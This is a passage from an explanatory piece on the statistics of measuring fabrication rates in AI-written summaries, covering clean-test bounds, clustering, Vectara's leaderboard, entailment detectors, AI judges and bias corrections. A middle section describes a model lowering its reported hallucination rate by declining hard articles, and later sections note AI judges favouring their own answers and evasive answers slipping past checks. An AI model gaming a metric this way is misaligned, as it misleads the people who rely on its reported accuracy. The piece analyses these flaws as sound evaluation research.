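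In another series of experiments, major omissions fell from 61 to zero, and the team wrote that it had eliminated them completely. The calculation behind the upper bound shows how little 25 clean notes can establish.

### How large a clean test has to be

Suppose a tester checks n summaries and finds no severe error. If the true rate is p and the errors are independent of each other, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5 percent:

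(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Clean outputs | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Although none of the 25 notes had a major omission, up to 11 percent of such notes could still contain one. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, a tester would have to check about 299,600 summaries and find no severe errors.

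The formula used earlier for the legal research tools fails here. With zero errors it gives a standard error of √(0 × 1 / n), which is zero, and therefore an upper bound of zero after even one clean answer. The exact method, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, works for any number of errors. For k errors in n outputs, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer errors would occur 5 percent of the time. With k = 0 this is the equation above. With one error it becomes:

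(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

If a tester finds one error in n summaries, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is about 4.74/n, so the tester needs about 474,000 summaries to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. With two errors, the tester needs about 630,000. These limits are one-sided. The more familiar two-sided 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, and its upper limit is about 3.7/n when the test finds no errors.

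The tester has to choose the number of summaries in advance, because someone who keeps testing until a run shows no severe errors can "prove" almost any rate. If the readers catch only 90 percent of severe errors, a test that finds none needs about 333,000 summaries to support the claim.

Tortus AI paid its doctors £5 per note. At that price, the test would cost about £3 million for two readers to check each of 299,600 summaries, before any senior review. Pieces reported writing 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, more than enough for the test. But at its 2023 pace, it took about two months to produce 299,600 summaries, and the company said its error rate was "improving rapidly". The test could therefore average over several versions of the system.

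### How often the wrong system passes

Even software with a true error rate below the limit can easily fail a test that requires no errors in 299,600 summaries. If its true rate is half the limit, or 1 in 200,000, it has about a 22 percent chance of passing. To pass four times out of five, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 1.3 million. A company whose product is only slightly better than claimed should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few errors.

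Small tests have the opposite problem, because bad systems pass them easily. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a system with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would pass safety tests of different sizes without a failure. These tests use prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but the arithmetic is the same for fabrications.

| Outputs tested | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
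|---|---|---|
| 313 | 73.1% | 99.7% |
| 520 | 59.4% | 99.5% |
| 2,100 | 12.2% | 97.9% |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | 36.8% |

Software that made a severe error in one summary out of a thousand, a hundred times the advertised rate, would pass a test of 520 summaries more often than not. Even 100,000 summaries without a severe error would not be enough to support Pieces's claim, since a system with a severe error rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would produce that result more than a third of the time.

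Kaur assesses how far a clean result should change a buyer's mind by comparing its probability under two possible fabrication rates. A test of 520 outputs would come back clean 59 percent of the time if the true rate were 0.1 percent, and 77 percent of the time if it were half that. A buyer who initially thought the two rates equally likely should then put the chance of the lower rate at about 56 percent. For rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, the same result would leave that chance at almost exactly 50 percent. Shifting the odds between those two rates tenfold would take about 460,500 clean outputs.

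Even a hospital that cannot confirm the vendor's rate can discover that it is badly wrong, which takes far less work. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 5,000 summaries would contain a severe error less than 5 percent of the time. A single confirmed severe error in such a sample would be strong evidence against the advertised rate. If the software actually made severe errors in 4 percent of its summaries, the rate in Tortus AI's best experiment, a hospital would very probably find one in the first 75 it checked.

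Testers can reduce the number of outputs they need to check by concentrating on cases where failures are more likely, but they then have to correct the estimated rate for that selection.

### Sentences, summaries and patients

The advertised rate was "1 per 100,000", but 100,000 of what? The chief executive's remark about one error in a million summaries suggests that the company counted summaries. If it counted sentences, the claim would be much weaker. For a summary of 30 sentences, the chance of at least one severe error would be:

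1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰ ≈ 0.0003

A severe error rate of 1 in 100,000 per sentence would be about 1 in 3,300 per summary. Across 5.4 million summaries, about 1,600 would then contain a severe error, compared with about 54 if the rate were 1 in 100,000 per summary.

The risk per patient is higher still, because the software writes about 14 summaries for each patient, based on the 2023 figures. If errors occurred independently, a rate of 1 in 100,000 summaries would mean that about one patient in 7,200 had a summary with a severe error. If the rate referred to sentences, about one patient in 240 would have such a summary.

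The choice of unit also affects how much reading the test requires. A company that counts sentences can collect 299,600 of them from about 10,000 summaries, a thirtieth of the number it would need if it counted summaries. Its bound of 1 in 100,000 sentences would be valid if the sentences were independent, but a buyer who mistook it for a rate per summary would underestimate the risk thirtyfold.

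### Errors that come in clusters

Sentences in the same summary are rarely independent. If the software confuses two patients' records, it may get a whole paragraph wrong. The same goes for a patient's successive summaries. A drug allergy that the software misreads on Monday can reappear in every summary until the patient goes home.

When errors cluster like this, each additional output from the same patient adds less information. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

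design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the average number of outputs in a cluster and r measures how strongly errors within a cluster are correlated. Errors in a patient's summaries are independent of each other when r = 0, while at r = 1 either all of the patient's summaries contain the error or none do. The effective sample size is the number of outputs divided by the design effect, and is roughly the number of independent outputs that would carry the same information.

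For a clean test of 299,600 summaries with 14 from each patient, the results would be:

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 299,600 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 130,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 40,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 1 | 14 | 21,400 | 1 in 7,100 |

The same applies to sentences. With 30 sentences per summary and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the company that wanted to check 10,000 summaries would need to check about 39,000.

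No one has published a figure for how strongly severe errors cluster in hospital summaries, so the true value could lie anywhere in the table. The last column is also approximate because, as Kaur notes, the design effect corrects for variance and does not translate exactly into a bound after a clean test. A model that represents the clusters directly is better, and testers should report its result next to the exact bound for independent outputs. Clustering always makes a clean test more likely at a given rate, so the bound for independent outputs is too low when errors cluster.

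The simplest remedy is to draw one summary from each patient. That would have been impossible for Pieces in August 2023, when its software had covered only about 72,000 patients. If the ratio of summaries to patients stayed the same, it had covered about 390,000 patients by September 2024, and the test would have used more than three quarters of them. Even with one summary per patient, errors could cluster by hospital or by the way a department keeps its records.

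The sample in the Tortus AI study is smaller than it looks, because its 450 notes came mostly from the same 25 consultations, which GPT-4 wrote up repeatedly under different instructions. This is a good way to compare instructions, since each is tested on the same material. It is much less useful for estimating how often the software would make errors with new patients, because difficulties absent from those 25 consultations could not cause errors in the notes based on them.

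### Zeros without a denominator

These calculations are possible only if the company publishes how many outputs it checked. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures about leading AI models and found just one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures included the information on clustering needed to interpret the rate. The review was preliminary and concerned harmful answers, not fabrications. But a report of "no failures observed" is uninformative in either case, because it could rest on 30 outputs or on 300,000.

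Even an exact failure rate depends on whether it is measured per prompt or per answer. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and reported four cases in which an answer was more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with an exact 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But the model answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 answers. Users receive individual answers, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the rate per answer. If each of the four prompts led to at least one such answer, there were between 4 and 20 of them, for a rate of 0.24 to 1.2 percent.

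A more recent study of hospital summaries did publish its denominator. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), doctors used AI-written text in their final notes for 57 percent of 384 discharges. Of the 100 summaries that received detailed safety feedback, reviewers judged one likely to cause moderate harm and none likely to cause severe harm or death. If the 100 were a random sample, up to 3 percent of such summaries could still be likely to cause severe harm, and up to about 4.7 percent could be likely to cause moderate harm.

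Pieces's software wrote a million summaries, but the company did not say how many of them anyone had compared with the patient's record, so the million cannot be used as a denominator in this way.

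## Vectara's leaderboard: how the documents and the detector set the rate

Checking hundreds of thousands of summaries by hand would cost millions, so large tests usually use software. Vectara, a Californian company that sells a platform for building RAG systems, has used software to check summaries for its Hallucination Leaderboard since 2023. The leaderboard ranks language models by how often their summaries contain something that the article being summarized does not support. In late 2025 Vectara switched to longer and harder articles, and several models that had scored below 5 percent then scored above 10 percent.

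### From article to percentage

Vectara gives each model an article and, in a fixed prompt, tells it to write a concise summary using only the article, without inferring anything, and to stay within 20 percent of the original length. If the article is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a set sentence saying that it cannot summarise it.

A detector called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, named after Simon Mark Hughes, who led its development) then compares each summary with its article and scores the summary from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of the tested model's summaries that count as hallucinated, so it excludes articles the model declined to summarise. Vectara separately reports the share of articles that the model agreed to summarise, called the answer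 rate.

Because the model receives the right article every time, the test covers only the last step of a RAG system. A product built on the top-ranked model could still fail because of poor retrieval, as Lexis+ AI often did.

### The same models on harder articles

The old test used 1,000 short documents, mostly news. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives a median length of about 217 words, and a quarter of the documents had 42 words or fewer. The best models had become hard to tell apart. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, a copy of the leaderboard page from August 2025, shows the top two models with hallucination rates of 0.6 and 0.7 percent, a difference of about one summary in 1,000.

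The new set has 7,731 articles on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. They range from about 50 to about 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*. Vectara classifies about half of the articles as highly complex. Its example of a simple text is a news article about panic attacks, and its complex example comes from a manual explaining which pins determine how a chip starts up.

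| Model | Old articles, August 2025 | New articles, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% with high reasoning effort, 4.9% with minimal | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |

The order also changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked behind 43 other models on the old articles but led the new leaderboard at launch, followed closely by models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, scored 13.6 percent and missed the top 25. These standings are a year old, and DEV.co recorded an update in May 2026, so the current order may differ.

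Besides changing the articles, Vectara rewrote the prompt. Its August page also names version 2.1 of HHEM, while its later material names version 2.3. The table therefore can't show how much of the increase came from the articles.

Results within the new set are better evidence, because the model, prompt and detector stay the same. Vectara found consistently higher rates for complex articles than for simple ones. When it sorted the articles into ten groups by length, rates generally rose with length too.

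As with the longer answers from the legal research tools, part of the length effect may come from scoring each summary as a whole. The 20 percent limit allows longer summaries for longer articles, and one unsupported statement makes the whole summary count as hallucinated, so the rate can rise even if the share of unsupported statements stays the same.

GPT-5's hallucination rates of 1.4 percent and 10 percent each apply only to the documents, prompt and detector used to measure them. A company that wants to know how often a model will fabricate about its own contracts has to test the model on those contracts, and it can't safely rely even on the leaderboard's ranking of models.

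### Refusing the hardest 5 percent

A model can also lower its rate by declining difficult articles. Suppose that out of 1,000 articles, a model would fabricate in 20 of the hardest 50 and in 38 of the other 950:

- if it summarises everything, its rate is 58 / 1,000 = 5.8 percent
- if it refuses the hardest 50, its rate is 38 / 950 = 4.0 percent

The reported rate falls by almost a third, although none of the summaries has improved. The answer rate falls to 95 percent, which should alert a careful reader, but the model would still have been eligible for Vectara's launch chart of the 25 best models, which required an answer rate of at least 95 percent.

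Readers can calculate how much the refusals could matter. If a model answers a share a of the articles and has a rate r on those, its rate on all the articles must lie between these limits:

lowest = a × r

highest = a × r + (1 − a)

In August 2025, Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1 percent and an answer rate of 89.5 percent. Its rate over all documents would therefore be 1.0 percent if none of the missing answers had contained a hallucination, and 11.5 percent if all of them had. The upper limit is unlikely, because Ecosyste.ms attributes refusals on the old articles to content filters that reacted to trigger words, and difficulty had little to do with them. Some refusals are also the right response, and certain scoring rules reward them, but the hallucination rate excludes them.

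According to the old leaderboard's page, Vectara got round this problem by calculating every rate on the 831 documents that all the models had summarised. This puts the models on equal terms, but it drops any document that even one model refused. The published table doesn't quite fit this description, because it includes rates of 0.9 and 1.5 percent, and neither is possible with 831 documents. For example, seven hallucinated summaries would give 0.8 percent and eight would give 1.0. Vectara probably scored some models on a different number of documents.

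### How entailment detectors work

HHEM grew out of research on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Researchers have built large collections of text pairs labeled for this task. Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model* lists five such collections for the first HHEM, including FEVER, which pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its score for each pair closer to the label. After training on many pairs, the model can score new ones. For the leaderboard, the article is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis.

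Vectara publishes some example scores for HHEM-2.1-Open, a version that anyone can download:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Berlin. | The capital of France is Paris. | 0.01 |
| Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny. | Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg. | 0.05 |
| I am in United States | I am in California. | 0.13 |
| I am in California | I am in United States. | 0.65 |

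The sentence about Paris is true but has almost no support from its premise, so HHEM detects something close to fabrication as defined earlier. The pair about Mark Wahlberg shows that the detector does more than compare words. The last hypothesis follows from its premise for anyone who knows where California is, but it only just passes, and a cut-off of 0.7 would have wrongly flagged it. Raising the cut-off catches more fabrications but also flags more clean summaries, so the reported rate depends partly on where Vectara sets it.

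Detectors like this need little computing power. HHEM-2.1-Open can check a text of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in about a second and a half on an ordinary computer. It gives the whole summary a single score, so one wrong detail among many correct ones may hardly affect the result. Tamber and colleagues tried splitting summaries into separate claims before scoring them. This helped HHEM-2.1-Open considerably on a set of particularly hard summaries but made little difference on average across four datasets.

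### How many fabrications detectors miss

Researchers test a detector by comparing its output with human labels. They often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and would be 50 percent for guessing. A common source of labels is RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinations in summaries, answers and business descriptions written by six older models.

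Tamber and colleagues tested detectors and AI judges on four datasets, including RAGTruth's summaries. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 77 percent. HHEM-2.1-Open reached 66 percent, a respectable score for the smallest model in the comparison.

The leaderboard now uses the paid version, HHEM-2.3. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares it with the open version on RAGTruth and TofuEval, whose hallucinations include subtler faults such as opinions stated as facts. The false-alarm rates for HHEM in the table below follow from the published sensitivity and balanced accuracy.

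| Detector | Test | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | RAGTruth summaries | 32% | 3.0% |
| HHEM-2.3 | RAGTruth summaries | at least 76% | not published |
| HHEM-2.3 | TofuEval, shorter meeting records | 59% | 2.8% |
| HHEM-2.3 | TofuEval, longer meeting records | 73% | 1.2% |

The paid version is clearly better, but it still missed between a quarter and two fifths of the fabrications about meetings. The RAGTruth results may overstate HHEM's accuracy, because Vectara trained at least the open version on another part of that dataset.

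A newer result is much worse. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a collection of detector scores from March 2026, lists a detector labelled only "Vectara" that raised no false alarms but caught just 27 percent of the hallucinated answers. A newer method, RT4CHART, caught 72 percent, though about 15 percent of its alarms were false. The Vectara entry could refer to a different version of HHEM, or the labels on this dataset could be stricter.

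Statistical correction can turn a reported rate into an estimate of the true one if the detector's error rates are known for the same kind of text. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's reported 3.3 percent, the error rates on shorter meeting records would give a true rate of about 1 percent, and those in the Wizwand entry about 12 percent. Neither test used the leaderboard's articles, so both corrections are only illustrations, but they show that readers can infer little about the true rate from the reported one until someone checks the detector on those articles.

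### Hard summaries and disputed labels

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) checked part of the old set by hand. It took summaries by ten models from the leaderboard and selected articles on which five detectors and AI judges, including HHEM-2.1-Open, often disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled 660 summaries of 66 articles.

Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", there were two labels for harmless or unclear cases. A "benign" hallucination is clearly not in the article but is true or reasonable enough that a reader would accept it. A "questionable" one is a passage that different people might classify differently.

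The choice of which labels to count changes the results substantially:

| Model | Unwanted only | With questionable | With questionable and benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

Benign additions are also fabrications, and counting them puts GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead of GPT-4o. The two models differ by only two or three summaries whether or not benign additions are counted, so their order means little.

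GPT-4o's published rate on the full set of old articles was 1.5 percent. Bao and colleagues deliberately picked the hard cases, so the 39 percent is not a better estimate of the same quantity. But it does show that clear fabrications were common among the summaries on which detectors disagreed.

The annotators also found the work difficult. When they labelled independently, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was still only 0.75 for the clearly consistent and clearly unwanted summaries, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category.

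In the first version of *FaithBench*, the best detector had a balanced accuracy of 58 percent on these summaries, and HHEM-2.1-Open had 51 percent. Choosing summaries on which detectors disagree pushes their scores down, because some of the detectors must be wrong about each one. The scores therefore don't support the conclusion, which people sometimes draw, that detectors are no better than a coin toss. The selection also leaves out articles on which all the detectors agreed, including any fabrications that they all missed.

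### Showing the judge human labels

In the team's next attempt, Tamber and colleagues introduced FaithJudge, a language model that judges a summary using other summaries of the same article, along with the passages that people marked as hallucinations and the labels they chose. With nine labelled summaries, it had a balanced accuracy of 84 percent on FaithBench's clear cases, compared with 69 percent for the best judge without such examples.

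In that test, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and 27 of 203 consistent ones, giving a sensitivity of 81 percent and a false-alarm rate of 13 percent. It flagged only 34 of the 84 benign cases, so it would miss many true but unsupported additions. Its sensitivity rose as it received more labelled examples. Different models probably make errors at the same points in an article, and the labels identify those points for the judge.

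Vectara now runs a second leaderboard with FaithJudge. For some models, *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates many times higher than those on the old HHEM leaderboard:

| Model | HHEM, old articles | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 7.7% | 9.8% |

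DeepSeek's model goes from the worst of the five to the best. The FaithJudge leaderboard uses harder material, so the difference in rates doesn't show that HHEM missed nine fabrications out of ten. It includes FaithBench's articles and the RAGTruth sources on which at least one model had hallucinated. It also counts failed responses as hallucinations, whereas the HHEM leaderboard excludes refusals.

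FaithJudge needs human labels for several summaries of every article. It can therefore assess new models on articles that are already labelled, but people can't use it to test a product on their own documents without first labelling summaries of them. Its standard judge, o3-mini-high, is also one of the models it ranks, and may favour its own output. A panel of several AI judges can reduce that risk, but Tamber and colleagues used a single judge to save computing costs.

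### A hidden test set run by a seller

Vectara sells the detector it uses for the leaderboard. Its post announcing the new articles ends by offering readers HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations. The company benefits commercially if the rates are high enough to worry buyers and if buyers trust HHEM to measure them. It has also ranked a language model of its own, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which came fifth in August 2025.

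None of this shows that Vectara distorted the results. Its employees helped to write both *FaithBench* and the FaithJudge paper, which describe HHEM's weaknesses in more detail than most vendors would allow. Vectara said it introduced harder articles because the top models had bunched together, and the old figures are consistent with this. But it keeps the new articles private, so outsiders have to take more on trust than before.

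If the articles were public, developers could train their models on them and raise their scores without doing better on other documents. Secrecy helps prevent this, but the protection is incomplete if Vectara still tests models through the developers' online services, as it did for the old leaderboard, because the developers' servers then receive every article.

However, nobody outside Vectara can check the new articles or their labels. Bao and colleagues could inspect the old articles, and they kept only 66 of 115. They discarded the others because the text contradicted itself, contained stray captions or advertisements, or required a knowledge of European sports that the annotators lacked. Outsiders can't tell whether the new set has similar faults, or how often HHEM-2.3 misjudges summaries of its articles.

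Vectara could publish a random sample of a few hundred articles with the models' summaries and human labels, and replace those articles in the hidden set. Outsiders could then estimate the detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate on the leaderboard's own material, while the rest of the articles stayed out of the developers' training data. Magesh and colleagues made a similar compromise by keeping half of their legal questions private.

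## FACTS Grounding and the errors of AI judges

Unlike a detector, an AI judge can also check whether a text answers the user's request. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) introduced a benchmark that uses such judges. It contains 1,719 requests, each attached to a document of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words.

### A check for evasion and a check for support

People wrote the requests in FACTS Grounding about web documents, mostly on medicine, law, technology and finance. One asks for a summary of a French study that compared pregnancies in older and younger women. Every request comes with an instruction to answer only from the document. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain that the average document has only about 2,500 tokens and that they removed requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. The benchmark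 therefore barely tests difficult inferences, where it is hardest to judge whether the document supports a claim.

FACTS Grounding counts an evasive answer as a failure, unlike Vectara's hallucination rate, which leaves out refusals. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The financial report supports this reply, but the user learns nothing from it. Three AI judges first look for answers like this, and the benchmark disqualifies any answer that all three reject.

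Each judge then decides whether the document supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim is enough for a judge to mark the whole answer inaccurate. A model's final score is the percentage of its answers that a judge accepts, averaged over the three judges. In the first version, the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores in December 2024 ranged from 61.7 to 83.6.

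Disqualification lowered the scores by 1 to 5 percent and changed which model ranked first. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 85.8 to 82.9, just behind an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Even so, the first check probably lets most evasive answers through. On 450 human-labelled answers, the judges seem to have missed between 63 and 81 percent of the evasive ones. The paper does not specify which class its error rates describe, but if they described the good answers, the judges would have rejected most of those. Because all three judges must agree to reject an answer, the panel can catch no more evasive answers than its least sensitive judge, or about 19 percent. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule so that the check would remove only the worst answers.

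### How often the judges agreed with people

To choose instructions for the second check, the team tried seven prompts with each judge on 402 answers that people had labelled. Their error rates treat an accurate answer as the positive case, so a "false positive" in their paper is a missed fabrication. With fabrication as the positive case, the chosen combinations performed as follows:

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Agreement with people |
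|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 11% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 5% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 17% | 81% |

The figures in the last column are less impressive than they look, because about 85 percent of the answers were clean. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with people about 85 percent of the time, more often than two of these three did. Jacovi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing prompts by macro-F1, which gives clean and fabricated answers equal weight.

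The sensitivities are uncertain because the published rates imply only about 62 answers with an unsupported claim. GPT-4o's true sensitivity could be between about 56 and 79 percent. The figures may also be slightly too good, since the team used the same answers to choose the best of seven prompts.

Jacovi and colleagues used three judges because models tend to favour their own output. They found that models rated their own answers 3.23 percent higher on average than those of other models. Averaging the scores of judges from three developers dilutes this bias, but the bias does not explain why Google's models took the first three places. As a judge, GPT-4o also scored both Gemini Flash models above itself.

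The judges differed far more in strictness. On the public half of the requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated 71 percent of the answers from OpenAI's o1-mini as fully supported, while GPT-4o rated only 50 percent as fully supported. This matters less for a ranking, because the same panel scores every model, but the scores themselves depend heavily on the choice of judges.

### New judges, lower scores

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced a second version of FACTS Grounding, alongside three new benchmarks that test factual memory, web search and questions about images. Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, now keeps the private half of the requests and runs the tests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the 1,719 requests but revises the judges' instructions and replaces the panel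 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

| Model | Grounding score, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 |

This table is a year old, and Kaggle has tested newer models since. In March 2026 Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter about AI benchmarks, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the search and memory leaderboards.

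Changing the judges lowered scores substantially. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists 87.8 for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently from the first version. Under the new judges, the two models scored 14 and 15 points lower on the same requests. The panel no longer includes a model from Anthropic, so any self-preference could now favour Google and OpenAI over other developers.

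Cheng and colleagues checked the new judges against human labels for 320 answers. Their published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49 percent of the fabricated answers and wrongly rejected 17 percent of the clean ones, while GPT-5 caught 68 percent and wrongly rejected 27 percent. If these rates held for every model, a model that never fabricated would score about 78, and one that fabricated in every answer would score about 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74 may therefore be close to the highest score a model can get.

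However, o3 and o4-mini scored below 42. Disqualified answers could explain some of this, but the judges' error rates probably also vary with the model being judged. There is more direct evidence that error rates vary with the material. With the original instructions, the three old judges caught only 15 to 29 percent of the fabricated answers among these 320, compared with 44 to 68 percent in the earlier test.

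### Correcting the flagged share

The correction applied earlier to one of Vectara's rates takes only simple algebra. Let r be the true fabrication rate, se the judge's sensitivity and sp its specificity. The judge flags some of the fabricated answers and, by mistake, some of the clean ones, so the flagged share f is:

f = se × r + (1 − sp) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives:

r = (f + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

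Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It can raise or lower a rate. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, the three judges had an average sensitivity of 55 percent and an average false-alarm rate of 11 percent. Before disqualification, they flagged 14 percent of the answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 38 percent of those from OpenAI's o1-preview. The corrected rates are about 7 and 60 percent.

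At these error rates, the flagged share exceeds the true fabrication rate whenever the true rate is below 20 percent, because false alarms then outnumber missed fabrications. Both corrected figures are rough because they assume the judges made errors equally often on the two models' answers.

### When false alarms outnumber fabrications

Sellers of document-grounded systems usually claim rates far below 7 percent. Suppose an assistant fabricates in 0.1 percent of its answers, and the judge is much better than those in FACTS Grounding, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. For 100,000 answers, the expected results are:

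| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

The judge flags about 2.1 percent of the answers, 21 times the true rate, and 96 percent of its flags are false alarms. The correction recovers exactly 0.1 percent from these numbers, but only if the tester knows the specificity exactly. In practice, the tester has to estimate it by running the judge on answers that people have already found to be clean. With 1,000 such answers, the standard error is:

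√(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044

This is 0.44 percentage points, over four times the rate the tester wants to measure. On average the judge would flag 20 of the 1,000 clean answers. If it flagged 15, the corrected fabrication rate would be 0.66 percent. If it flagged 25, the rate would be minus 0.47 percent, which is impossible.

An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the tester used 80 percent instead of 90, the estimate would rise from 0.10 to 0.11 percent. Vendors who want to measure rare fabrications should therefore focus mainly on how often their judge flags clean answers.

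### How many human labels the correction needs

Lee and colleagues show how to put a confidence interval around the corrected rate. Readers who use their formulas should remember that sensitivity and specificity trade places in their paper. In the terms of this example, the core of their interval is:

variance of r ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/c + r² × se(1 − se)/d] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has labelled. The tester estimates the judge's error rates on a separate calibration set of c clean and d fabricated answers, which both people and the judge have labelled. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples and limit the interval to between 0 and 100 percent.

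With 100,000 answers and a calibration set of 1,000 clean and 100 fabricated ones, the standard error is about 0.51 percentage points. The interval runs from zero to about 1.1 percent, and its upper end is eleven times the true rate. Uncertainty about the specificity accounts for 99 percent of the variance, so running the judge on another million answers would barely narrow the interval.

They advise labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten answers of each kind, and then dividing the remaining labels according to which error rate adds more uncertainty. In this example, the tester would label about 48 fabricated answers for every 1,000 clean ones. Finding 48 fabrications among the product's own answers would mean reading about 48,000 of them. The tester can collect fabrications elsewhere, because the calibration set doesn't need to contain the same share of them as the test set, but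 the judge must detect them as often as it detects the product's own. Taking them only from answers the judge has flagged would make its sensitivity look perfect.

If people have to label so many answers, they could estimate the fabrication rate without the judge. They would have to read about 16,000 randomly chosen answers to reduce the standard error to 0.025 points, a quarter of the true rate. With the judge and the correction, they would need about 400,000 clean answers just to measure the judge's specificity well enough.

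Lee and colleagues make the same comparison for general evaluations. None of seven judges beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. A judge helps most when about half of the answers are correct. At a fabrication rate of 0.1 percent, their formula implies that a judge's sensitivity and specificity would both need to be about 99.9 percent for it to be worth using this way.

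### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's count without estimating the two error rates. People label a random sample of the same answers, and the tester measures how far off the judge's count is in that sample. Suppose the judge flags 21 of 1,000 sampled answers and people find one fabrication. The judge's count is too high by 20 in 1,000, or 2 percentage points. The judge flagged 2.088 percent of answers overall, so the corrected estimate is 0.088 percent.

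Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. A refined version called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge's results only as far as they reduce the uncertainty. For the assistant that fabricates in 0.1 percent of its answers, about 1,000 human labels would give these standard errors:

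| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.51 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.45 |
| PPI++ | 0.098 |
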